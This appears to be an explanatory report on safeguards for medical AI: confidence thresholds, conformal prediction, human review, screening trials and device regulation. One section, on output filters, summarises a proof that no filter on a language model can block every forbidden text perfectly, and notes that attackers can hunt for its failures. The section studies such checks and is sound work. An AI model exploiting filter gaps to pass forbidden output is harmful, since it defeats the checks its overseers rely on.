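If 90% of the heat lies in a chest that fills 60% of the image, E is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. A good warning signal would be lower for wrong findings. The researchers used E alone and in combination with two confidence signals: the distance from the decision threshold, and the change in probability when the software mirrors the X-ray. They fitted the combination on half of the NIH test patients, as a supplier might before a sale.

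Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false positives. The table gives the error-detection AUC for these reported findings.

| Network and site | Distance from threshold | Map alone | Both confidence signals | Both signals and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
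| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Adding the saliency map never improved error detection by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi it made DenseNet's error detection worse. At the NIH, maps that concentrated on the chest had been slightly more common with wrong findings than with correct ones, so the combined model learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi this relationship was reversed. For DenseNet, it also reversed when the maps were made with LIME or SHAP. Much of the reversal probably came from the different mix of findings at each hospital.

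Refitting the combination with Hanoi's own labels removed the harm, but the remaining gain of 0.009 could have been due to chance. In three of the four pairs of network and new site, local refitting improved detection of findings that the networks had missed, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052. Chapagai and colleagues still recommend using local labels to adjust thresholds and confidence scores first.

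The way the maps are built helps explain the result. In a network like DenseNet, the full map for a finding adds up to the finding's raw score, apart from fixed constants. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it comes from the same calculation as the answer, so if the network mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumour, the heat will be in the lung, where a doctor would expect it. The maps were also imprecise. The hottest point on DenseNet's map fell inside the area marked by radiologists for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for a point chosen by another radiologist.

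Confidence predicted errors better than the maps did, but still only modestly well. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's reported findings were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% among the most confident half, those furthest from the threshold, compared with 50.3% among the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest. Even the lower rate is far too high for a hospital to accept the findings without review.

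The study measured only one property of the maps and did not show them to doctors. A radiologist might notice a suspicious pattern within the lung that E cannot measure. But Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model.

### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Some researchers conclude that hospitals and public bodies should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An interpretable model is one whose actual calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score.

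Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to a complex model, because an explanation that always matched the model's calculation could replace the model. Where the explanation does not match, it misleads users, and they cannot tell when this happens. A saliency map shows where a network found evidence but not how it used that evidence, and the maps for two different answers can look almost the same. Rudin adds that opaque models are often only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or attendance. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples.

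The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that reliability matters more than understanding, noting that doctors have long used effective drugs without knowing how they work. On this view, a hospital should choose the model that performs best in careful tests. The comparison is limited because a drug does not change when another hospital uses it, while a network's sensitivity can fall from 42% to 1%. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of explanations for individual predictions, but recommend thorough validation as the more direct safeguard.

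Another reply is that people may not use transparency well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

An interpretable model does not necessarily give a better confidence score. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025), a model scored visible attributes of each class, such as a camel's hump, and confidence was high if the strongest attributes all belonged to the same class. With one network, this score detected errors about as well as the class probability of a similar attribute-based model. The AUC was 0.809 versus 0.808 on a large photograph collection, and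 0.890 versus 0.893 on a smaller one.

A person can check the intermediate steps of such a model. If it clears an X-ray partly because it found no chest drain, and the radiologist can see one, the radiologist has a specific reason to doubt the answer, which a heatmap over the lung would not give. Checking takes staff time, and it works only if the attributes are the ones that matter for the diagnosis.

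Rudin's argument is strongest for systems such as dropout prediction, which use a few dozen recorded facts about each student. A school can ask the supplier to compare its network with a simple points score on the same students, and choose the points score if it is about as accurate. The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues supports Rudin's criticism of explanations but did not test an interpretable alternative.

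## When the model should abstain and a person decide

An organisation can use a confidence score as a guardrail by setting a threshold below which the model must abstain and leave the case to a person or another procedure. The answered share is the fraction of cases that the model answers. This fraction is called "coverage" in a risk–coverage curve, but that term has a different meaning in conformal prediction. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answered cases, but it gives staff more cases to handle.

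### Setting a limit on errors

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) aims to keep the error rate among answered cases below a chosen maximum, with a chosen level of confidence. Of the thresholds that achieve this, the best is the one at which the model answers the largest share of cases. This second condition is needed because a model that never answered would make no errors.

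Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of up to 2%. It runs the model on 1,000 labelled X-rays that played no part in training. With a threshold of 0.90, the model answers 600 of them and gets 6 wrong, an observed error rate of 1%. The true rate could be higher. Its 95% upper limit follows from the same reasoning as for a test without failures:

P(at most 6 errors in 600 cases, if the error rate is p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.96%

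The threshold narrowly passes. *Learn then Test* (2021) does the same calculation in reverse. If the true error rate were 2%, the model would make 6 or fewer errors 4.4% of the time. This is below 5%, so the threshold passes.

The limit applies to the answered cases as a whole, and only while new cases resemble the test cases. All six errors could fall on a subgroup of 20 patients, whose error rate would then be 30%.

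### Trying several thresholds

The calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. If the hospital tries several and keeps the most convenient one that passes, that threshold is more likely to have passed by luck. The table continues the example with four thresholds.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | 95% upper limit | Limit with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 0 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
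| 0.95 | 400 | 1 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 6 | 1.96% | 2.4% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 12 | 2.8% | 3.2% |

With the correction for four thresholds, only 0.95 passes, and the model answers 400 cases.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a less wasteful procedure. The tester starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step until the upper limit exceeds the maximum. Here the first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the hospital can use 0.90 and the model answers 600 cases. This procedure needs no correction for testing several thresholds, because the tester can accept one whose true error rate is above 2% only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

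The tester must set the order before seeing the results. The first threshold must also leave at least 149 answered cases, because fewer cases cannot support a 2% limit even if none has an error.

A stricter threshold does not always reduce the error rate, because a model can be wrong on its most confident cases, as model A was in the earlier example of ten cases.

A hospital that rechecks the model's error rate every week needs an upper limit on that rate that stays valid however many times the hospital checks. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates one by dividing an upper limit on the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly by a lower limit on the share it answers. If these are 1.2% and 60%, the error rate among answered cases is at most 2%. The hospital still needs correct labels for recent cases.

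### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, and coverage is the probability that this set contains the correct one. The most common version, split conformal prediction, achieves 90% coverage as follows:

1. Set aside 999 labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the model considered the correct answer unlikely.
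3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff. With n cases, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and put those at or below the cutoff in the set.
5. If the set contains exactly one answer, use it. Otherwise, pass the case to a person.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and the model gives a new X-ray probabilities of 67% for pneumonia, 24% for another disease and 9% for no disease. The scores are 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91, so the set contains pneumonia and the other disease, and a doctor decides.

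The correct answer for the new case also has a score, which makes 1,000 scores in total. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. That chance is the same even for a poor model, but a poor model produces larger sets.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration cases, the actual coverage of one system will usually be between 88% and 92%.

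Coverage is also a poor guide to the error rate among cases that the model answers alone. For a yes-or-no finding, a set with both answers always contains the correct one. If 500 of 1,000 cases get both answers, all 100 permitted misses can fall among the other 500, an error rate of 20%. A hospital that wants to limit errors among answered cases should use the upper confidence limit instead.

### Guarantees for groups and individuals

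Coverage can average 90% even if it is zero in a group that makes up 5% of cases, as long as it is about 94.7% for everyone else. This could happen if a model consistently assigns a low probability to the correct diagnosis for one type of patient.

Ideally, a method would guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input. Mathematical results that Vladimir Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman published between 2012 and 2014 show that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If the same input never occurs twice, a method with this guarantee would have to include each possible diagnosis at least 90% of the time, whatever the X-ray showed. For numerical predictions, the average range would be infinitely wide. The calibration data contain no other cases with exactly the same input, so there is no way to estimate from them how often each answer is correct for that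 input.

The hospital can guarantee 90% coverage on average for each known group by calibrating each one separately, with its own cutoff. In a sample of 999, a group that makes up 5% has about 50 cases, and its cutoff is the 46th smallest score. With so few cases, the group's actual coverage could range from about 81% to 97%. This method also requires knowing which group a new patient belongs to, and it doesn't help with a failure region that nobody has found.

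Weighting the calibration cases can correct for some distribution shifts. Suppose portable X-rays make up 10% of the calibration cases but 30% of the cases at a new hospital. When the cutoff is calculated, each portable X-ray then gets a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 0.78. This works only if the mix of X-rays is the only thing that has changed, so it would not help with the tuberculosis scars in the two-hospital example.

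### Testing the model and the reviewer together

A limit on the model's errors in the cases it decides does not show how many errors remain after a person has decided the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are in the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. The table shows what happens when a reviewer decides 200 cases.

| Arrangement | Errors in the other 800 cases | Errors in the 200 cases | Total |
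|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reviewer wrong on 8% of the 200 | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Reviewer wrong on 30% of the 200 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reviewer wrong on 8%, 200 cases chosen at random | 80 | 16 | 96 |

Human review reduces total errors only if the reviewer's error rate on the referred cases is below the model's, which is 30% in this example. The reviewer's error rate on ordinary work may be a poor guide, because referred cases are often harder. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the 40 errors that the confidence score did not flag.

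Some hospitals may prefer to have both a doctor and a model read every case, but they still need a rule for disagreements. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated two rules for chest X-rays, using separate readings by a model and one emergency physician. Counting a finding if it appeared in either reading gave a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 90.0%. Requiring it to appear in both raised specificity to 99.5% but lowered sensitivity to 45.0%. The physician never saw the model's output, so the simulation doesn't account for how that output might have influenced the physician's readings.

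### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold refers cases to a person based only on the AI's confidence, not on how well that person is likely to do. If doctors struggle with the same type of image as the AI, referring those images to them may not help. In learned deferral, a second model estimates for each case whether the AI or the expert is more likely to be right, and it can also take into account the cost of the expert's time.

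CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, was an early medical example. It used past cases with an AI score, a clinical decision and a known outcome to learn at which scores clinicians had been more reliable than the AI. On a large set of UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinical workload by 66%. For tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives with only three of five commercial AI systems.

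Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical. The researchers combined stored decisions, so no clinician worked through a list of only the cases that CoDoC referred.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) claims to be the first test of learned deferral on real medical images with human readings. CoDoC had already used real clinical decisions, so the claim holds only for the newer two-stage methods that the paper studies. The paper also combines deferral with AI guidance for the expert, which could make experts more accurate but also exposes them to the AI's mistakes.

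### Breast-screening trials

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence on dividing work between AI and people. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

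The table's final trial results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which takes them from an earlier report on the trial. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

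| Outcome | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher than with two readers. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate with two readers was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this condition but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

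The gain in sensitivity calls for caution. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more slow-growing cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The improvement was consistent across ages and breast densities, but sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without.

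MASAI tested one AI system in one national programme. In data from Norway, a newer version of the same software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave it to fewer than half of the interval cancers. An update can change which women get a second reader, so a programme should retest the whole arrangement before installing one.

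In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* studied a riskier arrangement, in which no doctor looks at images that the AI classifies as normal. Sensitivity fell significantly for two of three eye diseases. A more cautious threshold recovered part of the loss for diabetic eye disease but little for age-related macular degeneration, even though doctors had to review many more images.

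The UK is considering replacing the second reader of mammograms with AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. When the first reader and the AI disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. At one centre, the pair also reviewed every case that the first reader and the AI had both marked for recall. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Sensitivity was low with both methods because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.

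The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but only 8.8% remained flagged after this arbitration. Arbitration also removed many false alarms, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI flags. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators often had good reason to distrust it.

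The extra arbitration reduced the time saved. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, after allowing for the 8.7% of women who still needed two readers because the AI could not process their images. But arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the overall time saving is about 40%.

A threshold chosen on old images can also prove unsuitable in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of the same Google system at 12 NHS sites, where it ran without affecting care. The researchers found a distribution shift and concluded that the threshold needed recalibration. A much larger trial, EDITH, is about to recruit participants, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second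 Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that it will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites.

A doubtful case can also go to a better test instead of another reader. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women with negative mammograms but AI scores that indicated a high risk of cancer. Those who also had an MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure".

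### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act covers, is people's tendency to accept machine advice even when other information contradicts it. In the example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who is wrong on 8% of the referred cases leaves 56 errors in total. If the reviewer sees the model's answers and accepts half of the 60 wrong ones on those cases, at least 70 errors remain.

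In one of several experiments that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than in normal use, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this would happen in a clinic.

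A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten NHS readers found 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% with an AI that had failed to mark those cancers.

Training does not remove the problem. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors had received 20 hours of training in AI but reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

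Explanations may not help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise. Similarly, saliency maps hardly improved error detection in the X-ray study.

A more encouraging randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that doctors reasoned better when warned about the reliability of AI advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher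 than the other doctors' scores, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it does not show that the warnings removed all the harm from the errors. It also tested both warnings together, so it cannot separate their effects. The traffic light would help less if the other models made the same mistakes.

People can also ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. The same problem may partly explain why people in the NHS study overruled the model on cancers it had correctly flagged. A hospital should therefore measure how often its reviewers correct wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

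One possible safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. A fair test of this would measure the extra time it takes and compare reviewers who see the answer with others who never do.

Review also depends on people keeping their skills. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez warns that this comparison covered only the three months before and after the introduction, and that other changes could explain the drop.

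### Other guardrails

SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a guide for software engineers, recommends several independent checks, so that a harmful result gets through only if all of them fail. The table compares abstention with other options.

| Guardrail | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Reject a blurred X-ray or the wrong view | Misses errors on ordinary images |
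| Limit on permitted use | Do not use the model for patients with breast implants | Covers only weaknesses that someone has found |
| Abstention | Send low-confidence cases to a doctor | Misses confident errors |
| Fallback procedure | Return to two human readers during a fault | Needs enough trained staff |
| Appeal | Let a student request a new mark | Requires the person to notice or suspect the error |
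| Shutdown | Stop using the model when monitoring shows too many errors | Acts only after some harm has occurred |

Two checks are less useful together if they fail on the same cases. If each misses 20% of errors and they fail independently, 4% of errors get past both. That figure could be as high as 20% if a shortcut makes an image look normal to both checks. Testers should therefore run the same errors through the full set of guardrails and count how many get through.

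Input checks and limits on use prevent errors, but they also create work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a study at an NHS centre in Scotland where the AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they met its exclusion criteria. An old software fault had also kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, from reaching the AI. A hospital that had cut staff because it expected the AI to read every examination would struggle in either situation. Rejection rates should also be measured for each group, since a camera check that rejects dark images more often could delay some groups more than others.

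SE-ML also recommends time limits and a "circuit breaker", which stops requests to a model when its error rate is too high. Software can count crashes and missing outputs immediately, but shutting a model down for low accuracy requires regular labelled samples, a limit set in advance and a named person with the authority to act.

Appeals catch only the errors that the affected person suspects. A student with an unexpectedly low mark can ask for a review, but a patient whose cancer the model missed has no reason to complain until symptoms appear. The hospital has to look for such errors itself, for example by having doctors recheck a random sample of the cases the model cleared.

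### Why no general output filter is perfect

Language models can produce almost any text, so they need another guardrail, a filter that checks each output and blocks those a policy forbids. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that no filter can enforce every policy perfectly. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids.

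For some policies, no such algorithm exists. Suppose a policy forbids any computer program that would ever carry out a harmful action. Someone could write a program that first runs another program and does harm only if that one finishes. We could then use a perfect filter to determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed to be impossible in general. For such a policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless texts.

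The proof does not establish how often a filter fails in practice. A filter can still have a very low average error rate, although an attacker may search for the texts it gets wrong. Perfect filters remain possible for simple policies, such as a list of banned phrases, and in principle for outputs with a maximum length.

Software that controls actions can also enforce some rules exactly. If a hospital's system can detect and stop every attempt to change a prescription, it can block all changes that lack a doctor's signature, whatever text the language model has produced. For rules that depend on the meaning or effect of a text, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker the filter must withstand. They also want someone to have the information, time and authority to question the system's decisions and suspend its use.

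## Medical devices: what regulators ask for and what evidence they get

A hospital can guard against a diagnostic model's failures only if it knows where the model fails, and it depends largely on the developer for that information. Medical device regulators decide what the developer must test before selling the model and how much of the results the public can see.

### What the US regulator asks for

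Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The developer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it is about as safe and effective for the same intended use. A test on stored images is often sufficient. New kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical data. According to Grayde ai's press release *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, 295 of them that year.

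The agency's most detailed account of good evidence is a draft from January 2025, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It asks developers to cover the following points in their submissions:

- **Intended use:** who will use the device, on which patients, at what point in their care, and how much it does without a person.
- **Data:** how the developer collected and labelled the training and test data and kept the two apart, for example by testing on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.
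- **Results:** performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for subgroups such as age, sex, clinical site and imaging equipment.
- **Limits:** known weaknesses, in language that users can understand.
- **Monitoring:** a plan for detecting changes in performance after release, if the developer relies on monitoring to control a risk.

An appendix to the draft gives an example of a public summary with a model card. The draft is not binding, and the FDA had not finalised it by October 2026. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

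Binding US rules for several types of radiology software already require the labelling to describe situations in which the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor or when it is used on certain groups of patients. The labelling must also summarise test results by factors such as imaging equipment.

Devices that use generative AI may get separate rules. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on them in August, asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Under the proposed framework, the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

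### Changes agreed in advance

A developer that finds a failure region after release may want to retrain the model, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a developer avoid a new submission by including a plan for future changes when it first submits the device. The plan describes each change, explains how the developer will make and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks.

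The developer can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, a developer might plan to extend a scan-reading tool to another manufacturer's scanners. If the new version fails a test in the plan, the developer cannot release it under the plan. A new intended use would normally need a new submission.

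The plan's tests need a minimum score for each important group, because an update can raise average accuracy while making the model worse for one group.

### EU device law and its revision

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a manufacturer must state what a device is for and which patients it is meant for, weigh its clinical benefits against its risks, state its limitations, and keep collecting data after it goes on sale. For most diagnostic software, an independent assessor called a notified body checks the evidence.

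The regulation does not specifically require representative training data or separate accuracy figures for groups of patients. The AI Act adds both requirements, which apply to medical devices from August 2028. A manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one file, and a single assessment can cover both laws.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would largely undo this arrangement by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further legal act imposing specific ones.

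Parliament had already sought a similar change in the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed and kept devices under both sets of rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing therefore expected the device revision to become the main forum for the dispute (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

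The revision is not yet law. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 for a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council agreed a position five days later. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that the Council wants to streamline the rules for AI devices and stop requiring most products to be recertified every five years. Higher-risk devices such as artificial heart valves would be reassessed once, after five years.

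Negotiations can start once the full Parliament has adopted a position. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, expected that vote in early 2027. It also noted that some governments wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices. Those powers would determine whether developers still had to report accuracy for each group. Monitoring devices in use would also matter more without routine recertification.

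### The UK regulator's work on AI

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under older rules, which put many kinds of software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers mostly certify products in that class themselves. The MHRA plans to move much of this software to higher classes. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents faster.

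The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and regulators work out what evidence new kinds of AI need. The agency chose five products for the first round, including a service from Newton's Tree that monitors hospital AI for changes in performance. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

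### What authorised devices disclose

Researchers have assessed the evidence for authorised devices by reading the public summaries that the FDA releases. The largest such review to look for clinical studies, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* by Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), covered 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the summaries did not make clear whether a study had been done.

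*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. For Europe, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) found 639 papers on 173 radiology products, but a third of the products had none. The table includes an older US review, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), because it counted test sites.

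| Review | What it counted | Prospective tests | Several sites | Patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 US devices with a clinical study | 41 prospective, 12 randomised | Not listed here | 145 gave data by sex, 117 by age |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US devices | 53 prospective, 6 randomised | Not listed here | 660 gave no demographic information |
| Antonissen and colleagues | 639 papers on EU products | 16% | 41% | Not listed here |
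| Wu and colleagues | 130 US devices | 4 | 37 | 17 considered demographic groups |

Prospective tests collect new cases according to a plan, so they can expose problems with live image quality or staff behaviour that a test on stored images would miss. Antonissen and colleagues found that the share of papers with data from several centres had risen from 30% to 41% since an earlier review in 2020. The share with a prospective design had fallen from 19% to 16%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

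*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 US summaries on how much they disclosed about the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Summaries written after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021 scored only about 0.9 points higher.

The developer may have run a test even if the result is missing here, because FDA reviewers see confidential files that these researchers could not. Hospitals can't see those files either, so they can use a subgroup result to set a guardrail only if the developer shares it. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software.

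### The record of recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

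Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, but this does not show that a lack of testing caused the faults. Publicly traded companies sold just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because they have more users to notice faults or because they push for faster launches.

Lin and colleagues found that a similar share of devices had been recalled, 40 of 691, with 113 recalls in total. They also counted 489 reports of adverse events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. We can learn little about diagnostic accuracy from these figures. When software misses a tumour, the doctor may never find out, or may attribute the late diagnosis to a difficult case. A recall also happens only if someone recognises a defect in the product, and the company can often fix it with an update while the device stays in use.

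### From a weak result to a release decision

Suppose a developer has built software that flags bleeding on head CT scans so that radiologists read those scans first. Before testing it, the developer decided that the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity must be above 85% overall and above 80% for each scanner type.

| Scanner type | Bleeds in the test | Bleeds flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
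|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 282 | 94% | 91% to 96% |
| B | 220 | 204 | 93% | 89% to 95% |
| C | 80 | 56 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| All | 600 | 542 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The software passes overall but clearly fails on type C scanners, where even the upper end of the interval is below 80%. Type C scanners accounted for 13% of the bleeds but 41% of the misses. A hospital with only type C scanners could expect the software to miss 30 of every 100 bleeds, compared with 6 at a hospital with only type A.

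The developer should first look for the cause. If all the type C scans came from one hospital, its patients or imaging settings may explain the result, so the developer needs type C scans from other hospitals to check. Another possible cause is that the software ranks type C scans well but gives them all low scores. A separate decision threshold for type C scans could then be enough, but the developer would have to test it on new scans and count the extra false alarms.

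If a new threshold does not solve the problem, the developer has four choices.

| Choice | Evidence needed | Labelling needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | A new test on type C and a repeat of the tests on A and B | Results for each scanner type and the software version |
| Exclude type C | Results for A and B, and a test that the software rejects type C scans | Compatible scanners, and the result that led to the exclusion |
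| Add human review | A trial of staff and software together on type C scans | Who must read these scans, and how quickly |
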